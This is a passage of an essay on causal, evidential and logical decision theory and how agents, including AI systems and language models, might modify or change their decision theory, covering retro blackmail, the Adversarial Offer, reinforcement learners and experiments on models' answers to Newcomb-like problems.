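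An agent using LDT installs the patch because it reasons that the simulated agent is running the same algorithm on the same question. If the algorithm outputs "install the patch", both versions install it, the researcher sees this, and no one deploys the virus. If it outputs "decline", both decline and the agent loses $100 million.

An updateless theory chooses policies instead of acts, but that alone does not solve the problem. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of CDT that picks the best plan for responding to every possible observation and then carries it out. This version refuses to pay in counterfactual blackmail. It still pays in retro blackmail, because it evaluates plans by their causal effects and no plan affects the agent's original code. They argue that an agent also needs logical counterfactuals to take account of everywhere its algorithm runs.

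In retro blackmail, the frozen agent and the theory-bound agent both lose $100 million, even though the theory-bound agent could repair itself for free. An agent that could be persuaded to adopt LDT would lose nothing, provided the researcher could predict from its original code that it would be persuaded.

Soares and Fallenstein stipulate almost everything that matters in this case: perfect prediction, an honest blackmailer and a researcher who looks only at the old code. The case therefore shows that a CDT agent will refuse some repairs that would serve its goals, but not how often an agent would need such a repair.

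### The $10 ultimatum game

Yudkowsky gives another example, in which the exploiter is an LDT agent. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 with another. If the other player accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything.

Suppose a CDT agent proposes how to split $10 with an LDT agent that predictably rejects anything less than $9.99. The CDT agent takes this as a fact about the world. Offering $5 would get it nothing and offering $9.99 would get it a cent, so it offers $9.99. Yudkowsky thinks an LDT agent could take nearly all the gains from trade this way whenever it dealt with a CDT agent.

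In an online discussion in 2018, Michael Cohen asked Yudkowsky why the CDT agent couldn't protect itself in advance. If no rival existed yet, the agent could surely replace itself with something that nobody could exploit. For example, it might build a successor that never offered more than $5, so that an LDT agent that held out for $9.99 would get nothing.

Yudkowsky replied that the CDT agent would expect this to fail. It predicts that the LDT agent will keep rejecting offers below $9.99, whatever kind of successor makes them. A tough successor would therefore earn nothing, while a compliant one would earn a cent, so the CDT agent builds the compliant one. The LDT agent has simulated this reasoning and knows that holding out will work. Yudkowsky concluded that CDT agents pass this weakness on to all their descendants, and that both "lose all the precommitment wars".

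The structure is the same as in retro blackmail. The CDT agent treats the other party's policy as fixed and chooses its best response. The other party knows this and chooses a policy that is profitable against an agent that will respond this way to any policy.

### Is Son of CDT well defined?

Cohen was not convinced that an LDT agent could follow the policy Yudkowsky described. To reject fair offers from the "sons" of CDT agents, it has to know which agents those are. If a son were any agent created after some CDT agent existed, every future AI would count as one, because some humans have already reasoned by CDT. Defining sons by descent from a CDT agent raises a similar problem. Cohen asked whether other LDT agents would offer only one cent to an LDT agent built by a human programmer with one CDT ancestor.

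Yudkowsky answered that Son of CDT is a particular algorithm, as well defined as CDT itself, and that CDT agents seem likely to converge on it.

This did not satisfy Cohen, who argued that a CDT agent can create many kinds of agent that share its goals. If LDT agents would treat any of those kinds fairly, the CDT agent will notice and build that kind. Otherwise, LDT agents must be mistreating every agent that comes into existence after a CDT agent, which seems absurd. Son of CDT could therefore be "literally anything", depending on which adversaries the original agent expected to meet.

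Yudkowsky answered that Son of CDT is a particular algorithm, as well defined as CDT itself, and that CDT agents seem likely to converge on it.

Both of them are partly right. The rule that Soares and Fallenstein derive specifies how a CDT agent judges possible successors. If every problem the successor will face rewards it only for what it chooses, or would choose, the rule also determines what the successor does, except when options tie. But some environments reward agents for other things. For example, if a CDT agent expected a powerful stranger to give fortunes to agents that always pick the first option in alphabetical order, it would turn itself into such an agent. Two CDT agents with different expectations can therefore write quite different successors, as Cohen said.

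Cohen's objection doesn't help the CDT agent in retro blackmail. The researcher doesn't need to decide whether the agent it faces counts as anyone's son. It predicts whether the agent will pay by reading the original code, and no rewrite changes that prediction.

The ultimatum game is less settled. Rejecting $5 from an agent that will never offer more costs the LDT agent $5 each time. The policy is worthwhile only if it influences what CDT agents build, which requires the LDT agent to recognise what they have built. Linda Linsefors raised this point in the same discussion. A successor that hid its history, or persuaded the LDT agent that it had never descended from a CDT agent, might get fair treatment. A CDT agent would have a strong reason to build such a successor, because the disguise would *cause* better treatment. Yudkowsky's claim that the weakness survives every self-modification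 is therefore secure when the other party's behaviour doesn't depend on the modification. When the other party inspects the successor, the claim also assumes that the other party can trace where the successor came from.

Cohen also raised a second objection, which he acknowledged conceded a good deal. The first very capable AI system might gain enough of an advantage to prevent any rival from ever appearing, so no one would be left to exploit it. This may be true, but it concerns how often an agent would meet such opponents and does not change the argument about what CDT will repair.

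### How far the same problem affects EDT

Soares and Fallenstein also claim, in a single sentence with no derivation, that EDT is unstable under self-modification for similar reasons. Other cases support the claim that EDT is unstable, but the reasons are less similar than Soares and Fallenstein suggest.

In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an EDT agent would choose to bind itself before looking. Parfit's hitchhiker, as Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* presents it, has the same structure. A selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies finds an agent dying in the desert. The driver will take the agent to town only if the agent promises to pay $1,000 on arrival, a promise no court would enforce. The agent values its life at $1,000,000. Once the agent is safely in town, both CDT and EDT recommend not paying, since it can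 see that the driver has already brought it there. In the desert, however, both theories would recommend that the agent rewrite itself to keep its promise, because the driver would then see that it was sincere.

Soares and Fallenstein's own *evidential blackmail* case shows EDT's preferences changing in the same way, although they use it for a different purpose. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. A perfectly predictive and honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and sends a letter asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. The letter explains all this, so an EDT agent that reads it treats paying as proof that there is no scandal. It expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so it pays,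 although the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal.

Now suppose the agent knows about the scheme before any letter arrives. An agent that will pay gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, and when there is a scandal, it suffers the loss without getting a letter. Its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million. An agent that will refuse loses only 0.004 × $150 million, or $0.6 million. An agent following EDT would therefore rewrite itself to refuse. But if its first chance to do so comes after it reads the letter, it won't, because installing the rewrite would then be proof of a scandal.

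This resembles the CDT agent's refusal at time 3, but the cause is different. A CDT agent stops wanting a repair once it can no longer causally affect the relevant events, whereas an EDT agent stops wanting one once it *learns* something that its choice would otherwise have been evidence about. In retro blackmail, an EDT agent that has not yet learned whether the virus is out can treat its own acceptance of the patch as strong evidence that the simulated agent accepts too. It then expects to lose nothing with the patch and $100 million without it, so it accepts the patch, which a CDT agent would pay to avoid.

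This doesn't mean that EDT turns itself into LDT. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who each choose a successor. The successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice and Bob can each deploy either a "defect-bot", which never pays, or an updateless EDT agent, which makes the choice with the highest expected utility under its parent's original beliefs. If both deploy updateless agents, those successors will almost certainly make the same choice. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either kind, and she doesn't regard her own choice of successor as evidence about what Bob or his successor will do.

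An updateless successor would pay, because it would calculate that paying is worth −$1 + 0.5 × $10, or $4, and that refusing is worth roughly nothing. But Alice doesn't share the successor's correlation with Bob's successor. From her position, the chance of receiving $10 is the same whatever she deploys, and the updateless successor would spend an extra dollar, so she deploys the defect-bot.

Finnveden concludes that the successor of an EDT agent will cooperate on the basis of its parent's correlations and disregard any new correlations of its own. It would even look for evidence about whom its parent was correlated with when the parent chose it. Like Son of CDT, it keeps referring back to the moment of its creation. Finnveden assumes that nobody in the case predicts or observes anyone else's choice. He notes that if Alice and Bob could each see what the other had deployed, the updateless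 agent would be a much better choice than the defect-bot. He suspects that the result generalises, but he gives only a worked case, not a proof.

The result also raises doubts about the theories that are supposed to do better. According to *in defense of open minded udt*, it is only a conjecture that an agent using updateless decision theory would choose to keep using it. No one seems to have proved a "tiling theorem" for the theory, which would show that such an agent would build successors that reason as it does. Finnveden's argument is a reason to think the conjecture is false. An open agent that accepts the case for LDT may therefore find that its new theory recommends a further change.

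### Whether to trust the successor

In a post on updatelessness, the researcher Scott Garrabrant discussed "Son of X", the agent that an agent following theory X would turn itself into. He complained that such agents are opaque and poorly motivated, because people who understand X may have little idea what Son of X would be, and their reasons for liking X may not be reasons for liking the result. A commenter gave a reply that also applies generally to the worries above: if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself with Son of X, and if we don't, we are in trouble whether or not it replaces itself. Cohen took much the same view of CDT, saying that he would trust whatever agent an aligned causal reasoner chose to hand its power to.

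The reply answers one kind of worry, that Son of CDT is unfamiliar or no longer follows CDT. Someone who accepts CDT as the standard of good choice cannot object to it on those grounds alone, because by that standard it is the best successor available. By the same standard, when it pays a retro blackmailer it is making the best of a bad situation.

But someone can trust a decision theory about some decisions and not others. CDT's advice about fire insurance is as good as any other theory's, and it correctly recommends that an agent rewrite itself before someone copies it. Defenders of LDT reject its advice about predictions that have already been made. When a CDT agent chooses a successor, it makes both kinds of decision at once, because it must decide how the successor will treat both predictions that others have already made and those they will make later. Someone can therefore trust the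 agent's reasons for preferring Son of CDT to CDT while rejecting its reasons for preferring Son of CDT to LDT. In the two games with Omega, the first preference gains the agent $999,000 and the second costs it the same amount.

The other half of the dilemma is also partly right. An unmodified CDT agent would also pay in retro blackmail, so self-modification doesn't create that weakness. The commenter accepted that a poor decision theory would have some disadvantages, but thought other problems in building safe AI systems were much more pressing. Yudkowsky told Cohen that a CDT agent might be safe enough as a first very capable AI system if it did one limited task, thought only about things close to it in space, time and probability, and could not freely modify itself. He would rather restrict the agent than rely on its choice of successor.

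## How much a fixed decision theory costs in practice

Retro blackmail shows that a CDT agent can refuse a repair that would have saved it $100 million, but it doesn't show that any agent will ever be in that position. An agent suffers a loss that self-modification cannot prevent only if it meets someone who predicts it better than chance and acts on the prediction. The prediction must be based on what the agent was like before it could rewrite itself, because a CDT agent will repair a weakness that others could find only by reading its code later. The stakes must also be large, because ignoring the prediction usually brings a small gain, such as the $1,000 in box A.

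### How accurate the predictor has to be

In Newcomb's problem, taking only box B pays more on average when Omega is right more than 50.05% of the time, as EDT's calculation showed. At 51%, one-boxers average $19,000 more than two-boxers, and at 90% they average $799,000 more.

The threshold is this low because one prize is a thousand times the other. If box A holds S, box B holds either L or nothing, and Omega is right with probability r, then one-boxers average Lr and two-boxers average L(1 − r) + S. One-boxers therefore do better when r is above 1/2 + S/(2L). With $1,001 in box B instead of $1,000,000, Omega would have to be right more than 99.95% of the time. The Prisoner's Dilemma against an imperfect copy fell in between, with a threshold of 75%, so a predictor that barely beats a coin toss is not always accurate enough.

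Soares and Fallenstein give an example that doesn't involve Omega. An artificial agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers cooperate when they expect cooperation and defect otherwise, the agent is in the same position as if it were playing a copy that matches its move 90% of the time, and it does better by cooperating.

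Programmers are also the people most likely to know what the agent was like before it could rewrite itself. A CDT agent will rewrite itself to cooperate if they are going to inspect its current code, but not if they rely on what they originally built. Soares and Fallenstein stipulate the 90% figure and give no measurement of how well programmers can predict such a system.

### An offer designed to exploit CDT

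Whoever sets up Newcomb's problem gives money away, so there is little reason to expect it to happen often. Someone might therefore accept the arguments above and still keep CDT. But *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a problem, the Adversarial Offer, in which whoever sets it up makes money from agents who follow CDT.

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer can't make his choice unpredictable to her by randomizing.

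If the buyer chooses a box, there is a 25% chance that the seller predicted wrongly and it contains $3, so it is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average. He pays $1 for it, so on average he loses $0.25 and the seller gains $0.25. EDT and other theories that take one box in Newcomb's problem recommend buying nothing, which would avoid the loss.

A CDT buyer reasons that his choice can't affect what is already in the boxes. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Then

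P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

The two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The box with that probability looks worth at least $1.50 to him, so he buys it, expecting to gain at least $0.50. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

The scheme can work with less than 75% accuracy. The CDT buyer always takes one of the boxes, so a seller who guesses at random will be right half the time. If she does any better, she can adjust the amount in the boxes so she profits and he still buys. At 51% accuracy, she could put in $2.02. The buyer would expect to gain at least a cent, and she would make about a cent per sale.

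Oesterheld and Conitzer's example weakens the argument about rarity, because a seller who can predict CDT agents has a reason to look for them. They also point out that people are often predictable when being predictable costs them money. One online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a simpler example of the same point in an online discussion of the paper. Someone offers to play rock-paper-scissors with you, paying you $6 if you win and taking $5 if you lose. You know from experience that you win 30% of the time and lose 40%, so you lose $0.20 per game on average. A CDT agent still accepts the game, because whatever it thinks the other player will do, the average value of its three moves is a third of a dollar, so at least one of them looks worth playing.

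These examples show that the exploit is feasible with modest predictive ability, but they are not evidence that anyone makes a living from it. A human victim would probably stop playing.

### Paying to avoid the offer

A CDT agent that knows it will choose badly might pay to avoid the choice. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's second scenario, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she gives the buyer the chance to cancel Tuesday's offer for $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

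On Monday, the CDT buyer predicts his Tuesday choice as he would predict anyone else's. He expects to buy a box that has a 0.75 probability of being empty, so he values facing the offer at −$0.25 and pays $0.20 to avoid it. He loses that money for certain, although he could have kept it by turning down both offers.

An agent that used EDT on Monday and knew it would use CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the problem doesn't come from using CDT on Monday.

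Self-modification helps the buyer only if he can do it before the seller makes the prediction. If he can rewrite himself on Saturday, CDT recommends becoming someone who buys nothing, because the seller will then predict this and he will lose nothing. If his first chance comes on Monday, the prediction is already fixed. He therefore holds the contents of the boxes constant while he compares plans, and some plan to buy a box looks worth at least $0.50. He commits to that plan, turns down the opt-out and loses $0.25 on average, five cents more than the opt-out would have cost him.

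### How defenders of CDT reply

One reply is that a CDT agent should make itself unpredictable. If the buyer chose by tossing a coin whose result the seller couldn't foresee, she would predict his choice correctly only half the time, and he would gain $0.50 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that ordinary CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin, and at most permits it when two options look equally good. The seller can also discourage tossing by watching the buyer and emptying both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing would then cause a loss, so a CDT agent would choose without the coin and face the original problem again. A deterministic computer program can't make itself unpredictable to a seller who has its code.

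The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends a different version of CDT. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, he points out that Oesterheld and Conitzer assume the buyer calculates with the probabilities he had before he started deliberating. Schwarz thinks a choice should have the highest expected utility at the moment the agent makes it. As the buyer leans towards box 1, he becomes more confident that box 1 is empty, and box 2 starts to look better. The same then happens with box 2, so he should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than an EDT agent, who buys nothing.

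If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz still finds it intuitively better to buy nothing, and the idea that buying a box is right doesn't appeal to him. He thinks paying the $0.20 could make sense for someone who knows he is inclined to do something stupid on Tuesday.

This is a good reply for an agent with some privacy. It helps much less if other people can read the agent's code, because they can predict its indecision as well as anything else about it. Schwarz's theory gives that agent an intuition about what to do but no clear recommendation.

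Schwarz finds another case more puzzling, which he takes from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put $0 in the box she thinks the agent will end up with, $100 in the box after that, and a debt of $100 in the remaining one. Suppose the agent has taken A. If it expects to swap, A probably holds the debt and B holds nothing. If it expects to keep A, A probably holds nothing and B holds $100. Either way the swap looks worth $100, so a CDT agent pays $60 for it, gets an empty box and loses the $60. An EDT agent keeps its box and breaks even. Schwarz argues that the set-up favours EDT agents, much as Newcomb's problem does, because the predictor fills the boxes differently for them. That may excuse the CDT agent's reasoning, but the CDT agent still ends up with less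 money than the EDT agent.

CDT can be modified to refuse the Adversarial Offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a buyer who considers several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. He buys nothing, but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He is following Γ-maximin, the rule that led to a plan in the urn case that was worse than another by the rule's own standard. He therefore avoids losing money on the Adversarial Offer but can lose it in cases like the urn.

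They also consider a version of CDT that follows whatever plan the agent would have committed itself to before its first decision. This avoids the sure loss of $0.20, but it makes large decisions depend on trivial ones. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. The modified theory recommends taking one box, because on Thursday the agent would have wanted to commit to that. Without the peppermint decision, the agent's first decision would have come after the scan, and the theory would have recommended taking both boxes.

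### Learners that have no fixed theory

Unlike these agents, a system that learns by reinforcement, repeating the actions that have brought it more reward, need not have a definite decision theory. Bell and colleagues brought Newcomb-like problems into reinforcement learning by defining environments that can respond to what the agent *would* do, as well as to what it does. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) generalises their definition and gives a practical way to build such environments. The environment stores an untrained copy of the agent, trains it alongside the original, and uses it to determine how the original would behave in other circumstances. In a version of Newcomb's problem formalised this way, the best strategy is clearly to take one box.

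Whether a learner finds that strategy depends on what the predictor can see. Suppose a learner takes only box B with probability π, and adjusts π slowly over many games. If the predictor reliably foresees each choice, the learner gets about $1,000,000 when it takes only box B and about $1,000 when it takes both, so it comes to take only box B.

Now suppose the predictor knows π but can't foresee how each random choice will turn out, so it fills box B with probability π. Box B is then full equally often whichever choice the learner makes, and the average rewards are

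one box: 1,000,000π

both boxes: 1,000,000π + 1,000

Taking both boxes always seems to pay $1,000 more, so the learner lowers π. Each reduction also makes box B less likely to be full in later games, but this lowers both averages equally, so the learner doesn't account for it. It ends up taking both boxes every time and getting $1,000, when it could have kept π at 1 and got $1,000,000.

The same learning rule thus produces a learner that behaves like an EDT agent in one environment and like a CDT agent in the other. This learner isn't frozen, theory-bound or open, because reward is what changes how it chooses. It may also lose in one Newcomb-like problem and win in another. In the Adversarial Offer, if the seller knew only the learner's probabilities of choosing each box, the learner would settle on buying each box half the time and make $0.50 per purchase.

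### What language models do

Large language models learn from human writing before any reinforcement learning, and much of the writing on Newcomb's problem argues for taking one box or two. In December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of Newcomb-like questions for testing language models. According to *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal follow-up on LessWrong, they found that models that were better at reasoning about decision theory, and more capable in general, were more likely to take one box.

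The dataset has since become a standard benchmark called DTBench. The research organisation Epoch AI describes it as 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers, which a model can work out whatever theory it favours. Guessing would score 40% on them. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and have no correct answer. The paper *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives an example of a capability question: should Alice buy and wear a sleep mask before she enters a room to play Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes? To answer well, a model has to take into account that looking into the boxes could change what Alice will choose.

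Recent models overwhelmingly favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In the LessWrong follow-up, all seven models tested, which were current in early 2026 and included Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, took one box. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, tested 15 models on 64 problems that varied the story, the payoffs and the probabilities. Across 5,760 responses, the models' answers agreed with EDT's recommendation 84% of the time on average. In a later test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as the correct theory in all 100 samples.

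These models do not seem to apply one decision rule everywhere. In 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported pilot results in which models favored cooperating with a copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma less often than taking one box in Newcomb's problem, although the two problems have much the same structure.

The LessWrong follow-up also asked the models what they would do if box B might hold only $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, and most of the others kept their answer. Grok and DeepSeek both assumed a predictor with 99% accuracy and calculated expected payoffs of about $990 for one box and $1,010 for two. DeepSeek took both boxes, but Grok still took one. At that accuracy, EDT and CDT both recommend taking two boxes, so Grok may have been repeating a familiar answer rather than following a decision theory. The test was small and asked for the models'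 "personal" answers, so the details may not be reliable.

### Whether training or argument changes their answers

The best evidence that a language model's decision theory can change comes from training. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The experimenters wrote 32 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the model plays against a copy of itself. In one, two market stalls run by instances of the same model each choose whether to hold the standard price or slash it. If both hold, each gets 1 point, and if both slash, each gets 0. If only one slashes, that stall gets 2 and the other loses 1.

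For each prompt, the model produced 16 answers, and the experimenters scored each answer by its average result against the other 15. Slashing the price always scored one point more than holding it, whatever the other answers were. Training reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average, so it pushed the model toward slashing, even though each answer would score 1 if they all held and 0 if they all slashed. The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem when the predictor sees only π.

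The effect spread beyond the games. In 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely after training to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The claim that cooperating with a twin is irrational appeared in none of Kimi's 20 answers before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

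The experimenters chose conditions to make the effect easy to produce, and they think it very unlikely that companies train models on games exactly like these. They have no estimate of how strong the effect would be in ordinary training with many agents, and they note that further training towards a preferred decision theory might easily override it. Still, the result means that a developer could end up with a CDT-leaning system without having chosen one. According to the LessWrong follow-up, three of the 2024 dataset's authors were leading a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, partly because of this worry. The project had raised about $80,000 of the $800,000 it sought.

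Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether philosophical arguments change a current model's answers to Newcomb-like problems. The nearest evidence is anecdotal and comes from the LessWrong follow-up, which used the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about the probability that someone should assign to a coin toss after waking with no memory of earlier awakenings. Claude sometimes changed its answer after reading a series of posts that argued for a different one and being led through the reasoning, but it had only 55% confidence in its new view. Sleeping Beauty is a problem about belief, so even a solid result would not show that a model can change how it chooses.

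The Kimi experiment also suggests that the model's view shifts with how a question is framed, which can look like persuasion even when no argument caused the shift. In one attitude question, the experimenters mentioned that LessWrong users favoured one box about nine to one in a 2013 survey, and asked whether the model agreed more with EDT or CDT. The trained model chose CDT in 25% of samples, compared with 12% before training. When they instead asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained model answered no all 20 times, although it usually called the same behaviour irrational when the question didn't mention LessWrong.

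A test of persuasion would have to separate good arguments from bad ones, and check the model's behaviour in new problems as well as its stated opinion. Anthropic says models may be weak at philosophical reasoning because training depends on reliable feedback, and few philosophical questions have answers that anyone can verify. Anthropic includes DTBench's capability questions in an index of how well models reason when they have to rely on argument.

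### How urgent the problem is

People who agree on most of the theory still disagree about how much it matters for AI. In the 2018 discussion with Yudkowsky, Cohen was more than 99% confident that humanity would be safe if it built a superintelligent CDT agent that shared humanity's goals. He argued that the first such system could prevent any rivals from emerging, so a better decision theory would bring no further benefit. He wanted researchers to move to other problems, such as how to give an AI goals about the outside world.

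Much of this depends on whether several comparable systems will exist at once. If they do, each will have others to bargain with, and Cohen's argument no longer applies. Even if a system has no rivals, a single disloyal employee at the company that built it could use a copy of its original code to attempt retro blackmail before the system was strong enough to prevent it.

Linsefors's reply, that a successor could hide its descent from a CDT agent, has a similar limit. It works against a stranger who has to judge the agent by what it looks like now, but not against someone who kept the original code or can find out which company built the agent and how. So an obscure agent may be able to hide its past, but a widely used commercial system probably can't.

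Yudkowsky thought CDT might be adequate for one limited task, such as preventing the next AI project from causing a disaster, but not for an agent with no limits on its aims or thinking. He also argued that people who build a CDT agent should understand LDT first, so that they know which restrictions the agent needs. Similarly, he would trust a programmer who understood a complicated sorting algorithm but chose a simpler one because it was easier to debug, and would have much less trust in one who chose it because it was the best they could understand.

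The commenter who defended trusting a theory's choice of successor gave several reasons for working on other problems first. He thought that failing to control what an AI system learns or searches for was far more likely to be fatal. He argued that these control problems arise in almost any approach to safe AI, that they looked tractable, and that progress in decision theory wouldn't make them much easier. He also thought that a better understanding of how to build AI for limited tasks might make the decision-theoretic problems obsolete.

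Some defenders of the research don't dispute this ranking of dangers. One of them wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the main reason for studying decision theory was always that the strange recommendations of both CDT and EDT suggest people misunderstand something basic about how decisions work, rather than fear of someone building CDT into an AI. On this view, even a good estimate of what CDT agents will lose to blackmailers would leave out most of the research's value.

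The largest disagreement is about how much is at stake. In a debate on the AI Alignment Forum, one participant argued that every agent starts out in a vast Prisoner's Dilemma with similar reasoners in parts of reality it can never affect or observe. The correlations between its decisions and theirs predate the agent, so neither a CDT agent nor any successor it builds will ever cooperate on the basis of them. If most of what the agent cares about lies in those places, this loss could exceed all the others combined. His opponent, who defended CDT, replied that nobody can improve places beyond their causal reach, and that the question deserved perhaps 0.1% of AI safety effort, if that. Neither could point to an observation that would settle the matter, because CDT and LDT disagree about whether there is anything to lose.

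## How a philosophical argument could change an agent's decision theory

Suppose someone shows a CDT agent the case for LDT. If the agent uses CDT to judge whether to adopt LDT, it holds fixed every prediction that others have already made, even though the case for LDT is that it shouldn't. The agent can still learn facts from the argument or discover that it has been misapplying CDT, but it can't learn that CDT itself is mistaken, because nothing counts as a reason to think so under CDT.

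An open agent therefore needs another standard for judging arguments. Without one, a change of theory would just happen to the agent, as when training made Kimi more favourable to CDT. The agent might adopt one of several standards that philosophers have used to judge decision theories.

### Intuitions about cases

People often judge a decision theory by whether its recommendations seem right in particular cases. Functional decision theory describes the world in terms of algorithms. In an exchange on *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, a page of short posts on LessWrong, one participant asked whether the motive for this was to find a theory whose verdicts people already found intuitive. Another participant thought that was a good description and added that the intuitions were very convincing.

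Arguments about decision theory don't convince everyone, as the split over Newcomb's problem shows. The disagreement is sharper in a case called the Bomb. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right box is safe but costs $100. An almost infallible predictor has put a bomb in the left box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take the right one. The agent can see the bomb. Many people think it should obviously pay the $100. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because agents who would take it almost never find a bomb there.

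One commenter on *VDT*, a satirical LessWrong post about solving decision theory, asked what formal decision theories are for if the answers of Claude, Anthropic's language model, fit people's intuitions better. Another had different intuitions and thought people should probably design AI systems that would take the left box in the Bomb problem.

An agent's intuitions may also depend on the theory it already has. If Kimi had consulted its intuitions after training on games that rewarded defection, they would have supported CDT.

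### Success

An agent could instead prefer whichever theory best achieves its goals, but there are two ways to compare them. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers do better than two-boxers, but if the agent holds the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both does better than taking one. Even a thousand observed games would be consistent with both comparisons, so the agent has to decide which one measures success, and CDT and LDT disagree about that.

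The designer of an open agent could settle the matter by specifying that it compare whole agents, including how others treat each agent because of the way it chooses. This would beg the question against CDT, but it would suit a designer who wanted a powerful agent.

The agent would still need evidence about those results. In the comments on Wei Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a critic argued that good philosophy should make people stronger, and that people reason badly at length without continual feedback from reality. The critic expected to learn more philosophy by building a company than by thinking in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions that would clarify. Experience can clarify some questions in decision theory. An agent that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly can see which choices earn more. But feedback can mislead, as it misled the learner whose predictor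 knew only its probability of taking one box. An agent may also meet a blackmailer only once, and it would then learn from the loss too late for the lesson to be useful.

### Whether a choice survives explanation

The economist Itzhak Gilboa, who developed the idea with David Schmeidler, proposed a standard of rationality that depends on the person making the choice. By this standard, behaviour is irrational if one can hope to change it by explaining the theory to that person, and rational if it is likely to persist despite all such "preaching and teaching". The essay *Rational choice* gives this idea a formal definition.

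The main definition covers sequences of choices in which nothing is uncertain and the outcome depends only on what the agent chooses. Let T be a tree that shows such a sequence, and T* the set of all the outcomes it can lead to. C(T*) is the set of outcomes the agent would accept if it could choose directly from all of them. C*(T) is the set of outcomes it might reach by making each choice in turn. The agent is rational if, for every tree,

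C*(T) ⊆ C(T*)

In other words, its choices never lead it to an outcome that it would have rejected at the outset.

The essay illustrates a failure with a guest at a party whose host offers him one glass of wine and, if he accepts, a second. If he could choose between none, one and two glasses, he would choose one. But when he chooses between any two of these amounts, he takes the larger, so if he accepts the first glass he will also accept the second. He ends up with two glasses or none, although only his own choices prevented him from having one. If he foresees this, he will accept an offer from the host to limit him to one glass.

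A theory-bound agent could also make that repair if the offer came before the party. An open agent might not need the offer. If it heard the explanation while holding its first glass, it could accept that it was about to defeat its own purpose and decline a second glass.

Many choices still meet this standard, however. In another of the essay's examples, someone will accept one volt of pain for $2, and then a second volt for another $2, but would rather have nothing than both volts and $4. These preferences are circular, so whichever outcome he reaches, he prefers another. He can still dismiss the criticism if he would have accepted the outcome he got when choosing from all three.

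CDT probably meets Gilboa's standard in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer can hear the whole analysis, agree that one-boxers leave with more money, and still think he made the best choice given the boxes in front of him. A one-boxer is just as hard to persuade. The Adversarial Offer is a stronger challenge to CDT, because a buyer who pays to avoid Tuesday's offer can see that he would have done better by declining both offers. Such an argument might persuade a CDT agent to change its theory, but it depends on a conflict among the agent's own choices, which Newcomb's problem lacks.

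### Ranking future points of view

Under all these standards, the agent evaluates a theory or its results. It could instead evaluate the process that would change its mind. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn observes that a strategy usually specifies what to do in each possible external situation. He wants strategies to allow for changes in the agent too, since learning, forgetting, boredom, drugs and education can all alter what it believes or wants.

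He proposes that the agent decide beforehand which of its possible future points of view are superior, which are inferior, and which it can't compare. Gaining information or an education leads to a superior point of view, forgetting or brainwashing leads to an inferior one, and a change of taste may lead to one that is neither better nor worse. Roughly, the agent should seek superior points of view, guard against inferior ones, and not worry about the rest. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he expects the Sirens' song to put him in an inferior position. A former smoker refuses a cigarette he might enjoy because he fears becoming addicted again.

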